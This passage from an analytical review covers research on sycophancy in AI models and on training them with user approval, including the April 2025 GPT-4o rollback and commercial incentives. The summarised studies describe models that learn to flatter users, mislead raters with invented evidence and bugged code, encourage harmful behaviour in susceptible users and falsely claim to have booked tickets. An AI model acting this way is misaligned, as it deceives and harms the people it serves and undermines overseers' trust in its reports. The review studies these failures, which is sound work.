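Repairing the relationship included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effects on these intentions were larger in the imagined quarrels, at −1.45 and −1.03. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those written after critical replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after sycophantic replies.

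People preferred, trusted and wanted to return to the model that left them less willing to make peace. The invented table shows the same pattern. Because people were randomly assigned to the models, the result can't be explained by those with easier quarrels happening to get the sycophantic one. A company that chose between these two models by their ratings would choose the sycophantic model.

The experiments don't establish that users fared worse. Participants reported their intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or how the other person responded. Apologising also isn't always right. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd had at least blamed the person asking. In the real ones, the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A woman whose brother had stolen from her, for example, might be better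 off if she stopped blaming herself.

The experiments also had no neutral model, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. They compared endorsement with disapproval instead, so the difference of 0.49 may come partly from flattery hardening people and partly from criticism softening them. This hardly matters to a developer choosing between the two models, but it matters to anyone claiming that flattery made people worse than they would have been without an assistant.

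In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but the replies influenced them just as much. That is discouraging for Mill's followers, who would rely on warning users. An "AI wrote this" label is a weak warning, though, and a specific one about flattery might work better. People who got sycophantic replies often described the model as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently didn't notice the flattery.

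Judges who had nothing to gain from agreement have also favored AI advice. In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with the top-voted advice on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall, and higher on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek such advice again. GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, which gives some support to the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

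These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because a model can give better advice than Reddit users' favourite commenter on most questions and still side with users too readily when they are in the wrong. But the experts, like other raters, judged the advice by reading it and didn't find out what happened to anyone who took it.

### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, studied conversations and ratings from people using Claude for their own purposes, but did not assign the answers at random.

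Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mostly looked for conversations with the potential to disempower. In the woman's case, an assistant might call her brother a narcissist based only on her account, which could distort her beliefs. It might tell her that he no longer deserves a place in her life, and she might accept this without consulting her own values. Or it might write the whole message, and she might send it unchanged.

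A smaller Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Among the 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic reports severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where users are least able to check an answer, but in under 1% of those about software.

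To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample:

| What the conversation might distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
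| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The classifiers identified many of the cases in the last column by the regret users expressed. Someone who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up, so the low ratings follow almost from the definition and are weak evidence of hindsight. Users who acted against their values and never realised it would be missing from that column.

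The exception was people who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, but still rated their conversations favourably. Among the 1.5 million conversations, one group of about 50 such cases included users who became convinced of elaborate conspiracies as Claude agreed at each step. Some lost money, damaged their relationships or became isolated, and most still held their false beliefs. Hindsight feedback can't correct an error like this, because these users don't think the outcome was bad.

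The above-average ratings for mere potential are harder to interpret. The classifiers count it as potential when a user hands over an important decision, however well the decision turns out. A user who asks what to say at a job interview, gets a complete script and is offered the job has good reason to press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They found the same pattern in every subject area, so the higher ratings don't arise just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. But they have no ratings of alternative answers, so they can't compare A with B within a row of the invented table.

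Voluntary ratings probably over-represent people with strong feelings, and the classifiers are also imperfect. Their grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "none" as agreeing with "mild".

### Whether a preference model shares users' taste

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited such answers, for example by ending with a request to confirm a dubious claim. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering answers from a smaller Claude model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering.

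Next the researchers drew N of the answers, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and repeated this with larger values of N. The larger N is, the more strongly this procedure selects for high-scoring answers. Suppose that 30% of the answers to a prompt are disempowering and that N is 3. A preference model that always scored disempowering answers below the others would select a disempowering answer only if all three were disempowering, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. A model that always scored them above the others would select one if at least one of the three was disempowering, which happens 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of the time. If the scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the rate would stay at 30%.

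Selecting for high scores from a standard preference model for helpful, honest and harmless answers did little to raise or lower the rate of disempowering answers. This is a better result than the thumbs-up data might have suggested. But a preference model with so little effect also won't correct an assistant that already gives too many such answers.

The test covered only one preference model, and the researchers chose difficult prompts, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use. The grader also sometimes judged the same advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added something like "but you know best". And because the preference model was trained on criteria that included honesty and harmlessness, the test doesn't show which answers a model trained only on users' thumbs-up ratings would score higher.

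### People who follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 British adults, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and a company called Limbic AI. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with GPT-4o, choosing between health, careers and relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a second survey, which asked how they were.

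Of the people who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies and also received suggestions. People were somewhat less likely to follow advice about the problems they considered most severe, but 62% still did.

The researchers combined ten measures of health and wellbeing into one score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, whose mood had risen from talking about hobbies. By the second survey the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

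So the trial found no lasting benefit from discussing a problem rather than a hobby, which is different from finding harm. Around 6–8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of anxiety or depression or got reliably worse, and the rates were much the same whatever they had talked about. (The researchers had also installed a filter that blocked potentially harmful messages. Without it, 22 participants would have seen at least one.)

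The trial could easily have missed a benefit that reached only some people. If one participant in ten had received advice that raised her score by 0.3, and the others had gained nothing, the average would have risen by 0.03, which is inside the interval. A 20-minute conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to change a person's life much within three weeks, and a good suggestion about a CV might take longer than that to help. Every participant used AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. But both groups ended up roughly where they had started, so there is little reason to think either conversation had a large effect.

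The one favourable result came from giving the model access to participants' personal details. These participants were slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and their wellbeing at the second survey was 0.05 higher. The researchers also assigned this access at random, so it probably caused the improvement. Even so, these participants did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think the details probably offset a small harm from dwelling on a problem.

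Participants who followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for having made them feel better, and had larger gains in wellbeing than those who ignored it. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, so these differences may not show that the advice worked. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later. They may also report what they think researchers want to hear.

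Immediately after the conversation, participants had rated the advice on several qualities, including its value to them. When the researchers controlled for the other ratings, the value rating did not predict whether people followed the advice, but their stated intention to follow it did. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained more flattery. These results do not show whether people were better off for following the advice.

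A rating can also depend on how long someone has been using an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model with no personal information, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one that had a summary of a survey about them. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than the version did. A company that compares new users' ratings with those of regular users may therefore mistake familiarity for quality. It can avoid this by comparing versions among people who have used them for the same length of time.

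### A year with companion chatbots

Some companies rely less on what users say than on whether they keep coming back. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or role-play, are a good test of whether coming back is a sign that users benefit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of one such service, Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later.

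The people who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were the most likely to keep using it. After accounting for how users had felt at the start, Zhang and colleagues detected no direct association between early use and wellbeing a year later. They did find small indirect associations. Intensive early users tended to use it intensively later, and heavier later use went with slightly lower wellbeing.

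They also tested whether chatbots were taking time from other people. In the second survey, a person whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time with others went with wellbeing about 0.15 higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association:

−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.03

The published figure, which comes from unrounded numbers, is −0.02. That would be a very small effect even if it were causal, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. The researchers measured later use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. A man whose friends have moved away may be unhappy, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more, and the figures would look the same. The study also had no group of people who had never used Character.AI.

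Of the original participants, 63% did not take the second survey. Most of the original sample had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who came back had started out with lower wellbeing and had used Character.AI less intensively than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show how the missing people were doing. The survey would make heavy use look worse than it is if the heaviest users dropped out because their lives had become busy and full, or better than it is if they dropped out because they were doing badly.

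The wider research on loneliness is divided. Zhang and colleagues cite five studies in which companion chatbots appear to reduce loneliness, give emotional support or help people feel heard, and another five that link them to loneliness, unhealthy reliance or less time with other people. Both sets of findings could be right, because a chatbot may well comfort someone on a lonely evening, which a short experiment can detect, and still make her less likely to ring a friend over the following year. Long randomised trials could separate the two effects, but few exist. Sharma and colleagues report that one such trial, which tested chatbots that seek a relationship with the user, found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological and social health.

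Taken at face value, the Character.AI results suggest that continued use is a poor guide to whether users benefit. They are much too weak to show that continued use is a sign of harm. People who are unhappy for some other reason may return to a companion because it is available.

### A study that would settle the question

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of on heart attacks. To trust the substitute, they need trials in which the drugs that lower blood pressure more also prevent more heart attacks. A company could test approval the same way, with users who agree to take part.

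Researchers might build 20 versions of an assistant that differ in how readily they agree with users, how often they challenge them and how much they say about other people's points of view. People who ask for advice about relationships, work or money would get one version at random and keep it for several months. Another group would go without an AI assistant for such questions, to show whether any version was better than none. The researchers would collect ratings as usual. After a month, six months and a year, they would ask everyone, including people who had stopped using the assistant, what they had done and how it had turned out.

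The researchers would calculate each version's average rating and average later outcome, then check whether versions with higher ratings also had better outcomes. With 20 versions, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.6. With 6,300 people on each version, they would know its average outcome to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The study would include 126,000 people, less than 0.02% of the 700 million weekly users OpenAI has reported.

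They would need to do the calculation separately for each kind of request. Approval might be an excellent guide to users' interests for code, a fair one for money and a bad one for quarrels, in which case a company could keep training on it where it works. If it were a good guide even for quarrels, the case for overriding users' immediate choices would be much weaker.

Companies already compare versions of their assistants on their users, generally without asking how those users fare afterwards. Some people will still object to a trial that gives anyone a version the researchers suspect of flattery, but the trial could use only versions no more sycophantic than those already on the market.

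The follow-up couldn't rely on users' reports alone, because the Claude users who had come to believe false things were still satisfied with their conversations. The researchers could ask to see account balances if the advice was about money, but they would have to ask a user's brother if it was about a quarrel with him.

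## What happens to a model trained on user approval

A slightly misleading rating does little harm if a company only reads it, but training repeatedly selects for high ratings. A second factual question is therefore whether this selection widens a gap between approval and benefit that is small in ordinary answers.

### When selecting for approval backfires

An invented example shows that selection can help or harm. Suppose the woman's approval of an answer is V + F, where V is the quality of the advice and F is the approval gained through flattery. Her benefit is V − cF, where c is the harm per unit of flattery. Across answers, V and F are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. V has variance 1 and F has variance s², so a larger s means that flattery explains more of the variation in approval.

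If an answer earns approval A, quality accounts on average for A/(1 + s²) of it and flattery for As²/(1 + s²). Subtracting c times the second amount from the first gives:

expected benefit = A(1 − cs²)/(1 + s²)

Take c to be 0.5. The expected benefit is then 0.25A when s is 1 and −0.2A when s is 2. The table shows what happens on average if the company draws N answers and keeps the one she would approve of most:

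| Answers drawn (N) | Approval (s = 1) | Benefit (s = 1) | Approval (s = 2) | Benefit (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.3 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.54 | 3.4 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.89 | 5.6 | −1.12 |

A company that tracked only approval would see success in both cases, and more in the harmful one. Selecting harder for approval starts to do harm once cs² exceeds 1, which here means s above about 1.4. The harm depends on how much the answers differ in flattery. If they all flattered her equally, even heavily, s would be zero, and selecting for approval would pick out the best advice.

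In this example, harder selection never turns a benefit into a harm, because s fixes the direction from the start, but this is not guaranteed in real training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimisation makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Gentle optimisation does this if, among the answers the starting model would give, those that agree score higher on average than those that correct the user. Under strong optimisation the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can reverse the direction and make the model agree more often, even if corrections score better on average.

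The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with users' false beliefs. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections, and τ, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1. A model that began by agreeing with a false belief 10% of the time would end up agreeing 94% of the time, while one that began at 0.01% would end up at about 1.5%.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistake, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from a set of ordinary ones, agreement with the mistake became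 more common on those questions and less common on the others.

The same preference model can therefore make an assistant more truthful about most things and more agreeable about the rest, so the average may barely change. This may be one reason why selecting answers with a Claude preference model barely changed the overall rate of disempowering answers. However, the test by Shapira and colleagues covered questions with known answers, so it doesn't measure how often a preference model would score agreement above good advice about a brother.

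They also suggest that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because she will tend to favour answers that match her own beliefs. Thumbs-up ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. The suggestion is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Early experiments with human raters

Researchers already had evidence in 2023 that raters reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants on four writing tasks and found sycophancy in all five. For instance, an assistant would praise an argument more if the user said he liked it. To look for a cause, the researchers used GPT-4 to label the features of about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs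 was among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness.

The preference model for Claude 2 scored well-written answers that confirmed a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won about 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore probably came from the model rewarding fuller answers, which is easier to fix than rewarding flattery.

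In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models on reading comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. People accepted more answers after the training, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. Some models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, or to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people ran.

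These judges wanted correct answers and were not in a dispute where a model could take sides. F in the invented example should therefore include anything that wins approval without improving the advice, such as a confident tone or a convincing but false explanation. The judges might have caught more mistakes with more time, but few users spend ten minutes checking an answer before they rate it.

### A model trained on simulated users

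A model has no information about individual paid raters, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users tell it about themselves, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what a model might learn to do with that information.

They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose safety training already led it to behave well in nearly all of their scenarios. The training then repeated four steps:

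1. The model talked to simulated users, played in most scenarios by the original Llama model.
2. The simulated users rated the conversations.
3. The researchers labelled the conversations with especially high or low ratings as thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model to produce more of the first kind and less of the second, then returned to the first step.

Training stopped when the ratings levelled off. It used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than methods that need pairs of answers.

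The scenarios covered four kinds of use. In therapy conversations, users wanted support for behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage it. In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error, so the model learned to claim it had bought the ticket. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, including extreme ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

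At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. So they made most of the therapy users reward good advice and a small share reward bad advice. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

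Training on approval favours a model that gives harmful advice only to the users who reward it. Suppose 2% of users rate harmful advice +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96, and one that gives everyone harmful advice averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart averages 1. The company would see only a small rise in its average rating, and a random check of 500 conversations would include about ten with the users at risk.

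The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. They mixed in existing safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. Different versions of this filter used a general instruction, a list of written principles or a five-point scale of harm, and one version used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about tickets, but the model learned instead to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

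Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models. When the researchers mixed safety data into the training data, the therapy model's scores sometimes improved even though the harm remained. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, since it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The simulation can't show how many real people would reward such advice, or how easily a model could recognise them. Williams and colleagues described the users at risk as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot, though they report that the effect remained without those descriptions. They also call the setup for harmful decisions unrealistic, because users who took the bad advice always enjoyed the result. The models were small by today's standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters). Apart from the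 safeguards, the simulated users' approval was the only reward, whereas a company would normally combine it with others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined user approval with other rewards in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and still had to withdraw the update. For such updates, OpenAI says it often tests many small changes separately and then combines them in a single model. The April changes included some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, one of which added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

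OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, but it doesn't say what that signal was. A reward can lose influence even if nobody changes it, because each added reward reduces its share of the total.

The new model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody formally raised sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' doubts, and released the model.

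The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI says the withdrawn model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, so it would probably have given answer A to the woman with the furious message.

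OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to what its testers notice. It also promised to let volunteers try some models early and to explain its updates more fully. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Keeping them is defensible, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it makes the new tests more important.

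OpenAI is more cautious than the many people who cite this episode as proof that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes models sycophantic. Its early assessment is that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It thinks user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. It hasn't published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The failure of the A/B test is better established, since users' approval was part of the evidence for releasing a model that the company withdrew within days.

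### How sycophantic current models are

Current models still often give in when users keep pressing them. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. One language model played the user, adapting to each reply, and another graded the conversations. In one conversation, a user anxious about a performance review presses the model to justify manipulating test data.

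With ordinary instructions, models were sycophantic in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations. GPT-6 Astra was near the bottom, at 27.4%. In 94% of the failures, the passage the grader cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

These percentages don't measure how often the models flatter people in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to be difficult. They also made two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the version it failed. This probably inflates DeepSeek's rate of 42.3% relative to the other models' rates. The grader's agreement with human labels was only moderate, about the same as people's agreement with each other.

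Pulipaka and colleagues then told the models to put accuracy first. Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%, but both models became colder. In separate scenarios that tested whether they acknowledged what users had shared and described it accurately, Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, lowered the sycophancy rate to 8.2% for Astra and 24.9% for Gemini without making either colder. The researchers had tuned that third set to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

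After training, these models could still disagree when instructed to, so a company can reduce flattery without retraining them. But the conversations lasted only ten turns, and someone who wants reassurance every night will push much harder for it.

Models look better on other tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran recent models on *SycophancyEval*, an older test of whether a model echoes opinions, retracts correct answers or accepts false premises, and found almost no sycophancy. The researchers think the test has become too easy for recent models. When they tried ten posts by people Reddit readers had judged to be at fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the poster's framing half the time.

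A journalist's five informal prompts in TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* produced a similar pattern. ChatGPT rejected the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, even when she claimed to have researched it, but it judged from one conversation that her intelligence was "clearly above average". Five prompts are weak evidence, but it would make sense if developers had made the most progress on mistakes they can easily check.

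Sycophancy scores also depend on how the test is worded. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing a user's claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes how sycophantic a model appears. Scores from different tests are therefore a poor basis for judging whether models in general have become more or less sycophantic since 2025.

### Learning from feedback as it arrives

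Few published studies train a model on live user reactions and then check what else changed. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes one such study, in which Han and colleagues (2025) used a method called RLUF. They trained a preference model to predict whether users of a live product would react positively. The method produced a gain in live use but also pushed the assistant to exploit the signal, so the developers had to balance that signal against helpfulness and safety. Nie and colleagues at Meta found their models of user reactions too easy to exploit and used them only to help rank answers.

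In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran much longer experiments, but with simulated users and very small models. Each day, a 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped for its users in a simulated store. Each night, it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp compared different judges and regularly tested the model on 50 shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. In another experiment, the judge was a second small model that read only the user's request and reaction. The simulated users were often polite when the model failed. The model bought nothing for one user, who still thanked it warmly and left, and the judge gave that reaction the top rating. Three of five models collapsed after the first night, having learned from one to three such thank-yous,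 and mostly stopped buying anything.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the next five models stayed close to 62 for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still accurate, but few. So throwing away every doubtful rating may not solve a company's problem.

In a separate customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures that a customer had thanked it for. As in the programmer's case, a rating can't reflect information the user doesn't have.

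The study has a single author, who also wrote the simulated shoppers, and a model this small may collapse much more easily than a commercial assistant. The study is also about completing tasks, not flattery. But politeness alone could harm a model, even when users did not want praise. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the larger the share of failures among a model's lessons, the worse its final performance (a rank correlation of −0.81).

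### Separating approval from other causes

Sycophancy can appear in a model before anyone trains it on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or gave overly validating or indirect social advice. These are the percentages immediately before and after preference training:

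| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Sycophantic social advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, and the average change across all nine was only 0.3 percentage points. On social advice, the models already scored between 41% and 53% after learning only to predict text, and the largest increase generally came during training on example exchanges. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points during the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

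This is good evidence against the idea that sycophancy comes only from preference training, but weaker evidence that approval is harmless. Commercial models that had already gone through preference training generated many of the example exchanges, which could have passed on a tendency to agree with users. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that the preferred answers in all three sets of preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, judging by a pattern they had identified in each model's internal activity. None of the three models was trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from its own users.

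How much people favor agreeable answers also depends on where the preferences come from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, compared three sets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 23.4 points when the user had made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships. In Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited annotators in five countries, the preferred answer to such claims was slightly more often the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points.

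This result counts against training on users' votes about family quarrels. But the two sets also contain different conversations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of asking users instead of recruited annotators. The researchers also didn't train a model on either set.

One experiment showed that a model can learn sycophancy with no human approval involved. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favour agreement, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, small Llama models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite. The difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen the values to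 produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions.

Memory is another cause, and it acts after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a paragraph about the user directly before her question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, but the result fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made the problem worse.

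To measure the effect of training on approval, a developer could train several copies of one model that differ only in how they use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first copy would get no reward based on the ratings, the second would get a reward trained on them, and the third would get a reward of the same weight trained on the same ratings shuffled at random among the answers. The shuffled ratings would still dilute the other rewards, but they would contain no information about what users liked. If the second copy became more sycophantic than the third, the cause would be what users approved of. If both became equally sycophantic, and more so than the first, the cause would be the dilution of the other rewards. A fourth copy could learn from paid raters' verdicts on the same answers, which would show whether training on users' ratings produces more sycophancy than training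 on paid raters' verdicts.

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, so the developer would also need to test combinations. For the three changes that OpenAI named, that means eight models, with each change either present or absent, and several training runs of each to allow for chance. The starting model should have learned from example exchanges written by people or by models with no preference training. The developer should test every trained model in long conversations, with and without a user profile, and report results separately for people who seem especially easy to sway.

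Companies could run the first round on ratings they already have, without releasing any of these models to the public. Later rounds would be harder, because each new model gives new answers that somebody has to rate. Simulated users could rate some of them, but only real users can show whether people keep approving as the flattery increases.

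## How commercial goals shape what assistants are trained to do

If an experiment like that showed that training on users' ratings makes an assistant flatter people, the company would still have to decide whether to stop, and it might lose customers if it did. A third factual question is therefore whether competition for users makes assistants serve users' interests better or worse.

Competition may push companies to serve users' interests, because companies want to limit churn, the rate at which customers leave. A user who sends a message on her assistant's advice and regrets it may cancel her subscription and warn her friends. Large companies also have reputations to protect, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. Businesses that buy assistants can be stricter than individual users. A firm that uses one to answer its customers can count how many problems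 the assistant solved, and may agree to pay only for those.

But customers can only punish a failure they notice. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. A more flattering assistant lowers the cancellation rate to 4% for everyone except those who realise it has misled them, which raises their average payment to $500. Those who do realise leave after two months, having paid $40. The company still earns more as long as fewer than about 22% of subscribers realise. It also loses no revenue when the assistant's answers harm people who were never customers, such as the woman's brother.

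Payment by results protects the interests of whoever is paying, not necessarily those of the user. If a shop pays for each television its AI assistant sells, competition will produce an assistant that is good at selling televisions, but a customer who wanted 8K resolution may still go home without it.

### How the company gets paid

The incentive also depends on how the company makes money. Suppose each message costs the company one cent to answer, and constant reassurance adds 20 messages to the woman's conversation. A company that charges a flat subscription loses 20 cents. One that charges three cents a message gains 40 cents, and one that earns 10 cents from an ad after every fifth message gains 20 cents.

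This makes subscriptions look safest, but the company also wants her to renew. The long conversation covers its cost if it raises her chance of paying another $20 by just one percentage point. So although the company has no reason to prolong a conversation for its own sake, it still has a reason to make her feel that she can't do without the assistant.

Usage fees are flawed because the seller earns more from a long-winded answer, but the customers who pay them are mostly businesses and software developers, who check their bills and can switch suppliers. People who use a free assistant with ads never get a bill. They give it their time and attention instead, which people are much worse at tracking than money.

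### Engagement as the goal at Meta

Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, has published an unusually detailed account of training models for a commercial goal. In it, Nie and colleagues describe their work on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They define their goal as improving engagement, and contrast these characters with assistants whose main purpose is to be knowledgeable and truthful. Starting from Llama 3.1, they built 15 generations of the model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

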